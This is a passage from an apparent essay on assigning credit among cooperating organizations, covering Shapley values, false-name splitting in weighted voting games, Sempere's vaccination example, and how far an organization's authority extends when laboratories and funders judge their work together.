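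Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize or assigning credit afterwards, when nobody has to decide whether to take part.

### Splitting up to earn more credit

Even dividing credit requires deciding who the participants are. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when one participant splits into two. Its examples are about votes, but they also apply to money. Suppose three foundations have $2 million each, and one divides itself into two arms with $1 million each. The table shows how the split affects that foundation's share of the credit for a project that needs a minimum sum.

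| Minimum sum | Share before the split | The two arms' combined share |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $5 million | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $4 million | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At $6 million, all four organizations are necessary after the split, and each gets a quarter. At $5 million, the project needs only one of the two arms, so each arm gets a twelfth. In all three cases, the project receives the same money from the same people. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a participant's share.

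An organization's share of the credit can also depend on how someone counts its partners. In an example from Sempere, a state in India vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 for $100,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, so it spends 40 cents per vaccination credited to it. If the government counts as ten organizations that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for an eleventh and spends $2.20 per credited vaccination.

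Basteck and Huettner show that, under the Shapley value, a group of participants can't raise its combined share by moving credit among its members, provided that its own total and what outsiders add stay the same. But this result assumes a fixed list of participants, so it doesn't cover the foundation that changed the list by splitting in two.

### Where an organization's authority ends

Group agency is most useful here for asking who authorized a decision. A team at the laboratory chooses which tests to run because the laboratory gave it that job, and the laboratory could take the job back or set one policy for all its teams. The team should therefore judge its tests together with the laboratory's other tests, even if it is also a small group agent. The team has no similar reason to include the whole field's work, because the field didn't give the laboratory its job and can't set its policy.

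If a ministry runs several government laboratories and decides what each one tests, the laboratories' safety work should be judged together. A private foundation that only pays for a laboratory's work doesn't have that control. It can judge its grants together, and the laboratory can judge its projects together, but each must take into account that its success partly depends on the other's. If the grant agreement lets the foundation choose the laboratory's projects, those choices are also the foundation's.

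This boundary is principled because it follows the options that an organization can choose between. It doesn't cover private choices, such as a researcher's decision to resign. It also doesn't help the unconnected crews. They can count one another only under a wider limit that they have to set themselves.

Some cases also fall between one organization and two. Suppose two laboratories agree to run a joint testing programme, but either can leave with a month's notice. They can plan next week's tests as one agent, and perhaps next month's, but neither can commit the other to ten years of work. If the programme would pass their threshold only after ten years, they must decide how firm an agreement has to be before they may count those years together. The theory of group agency does not specify how firm it must be.
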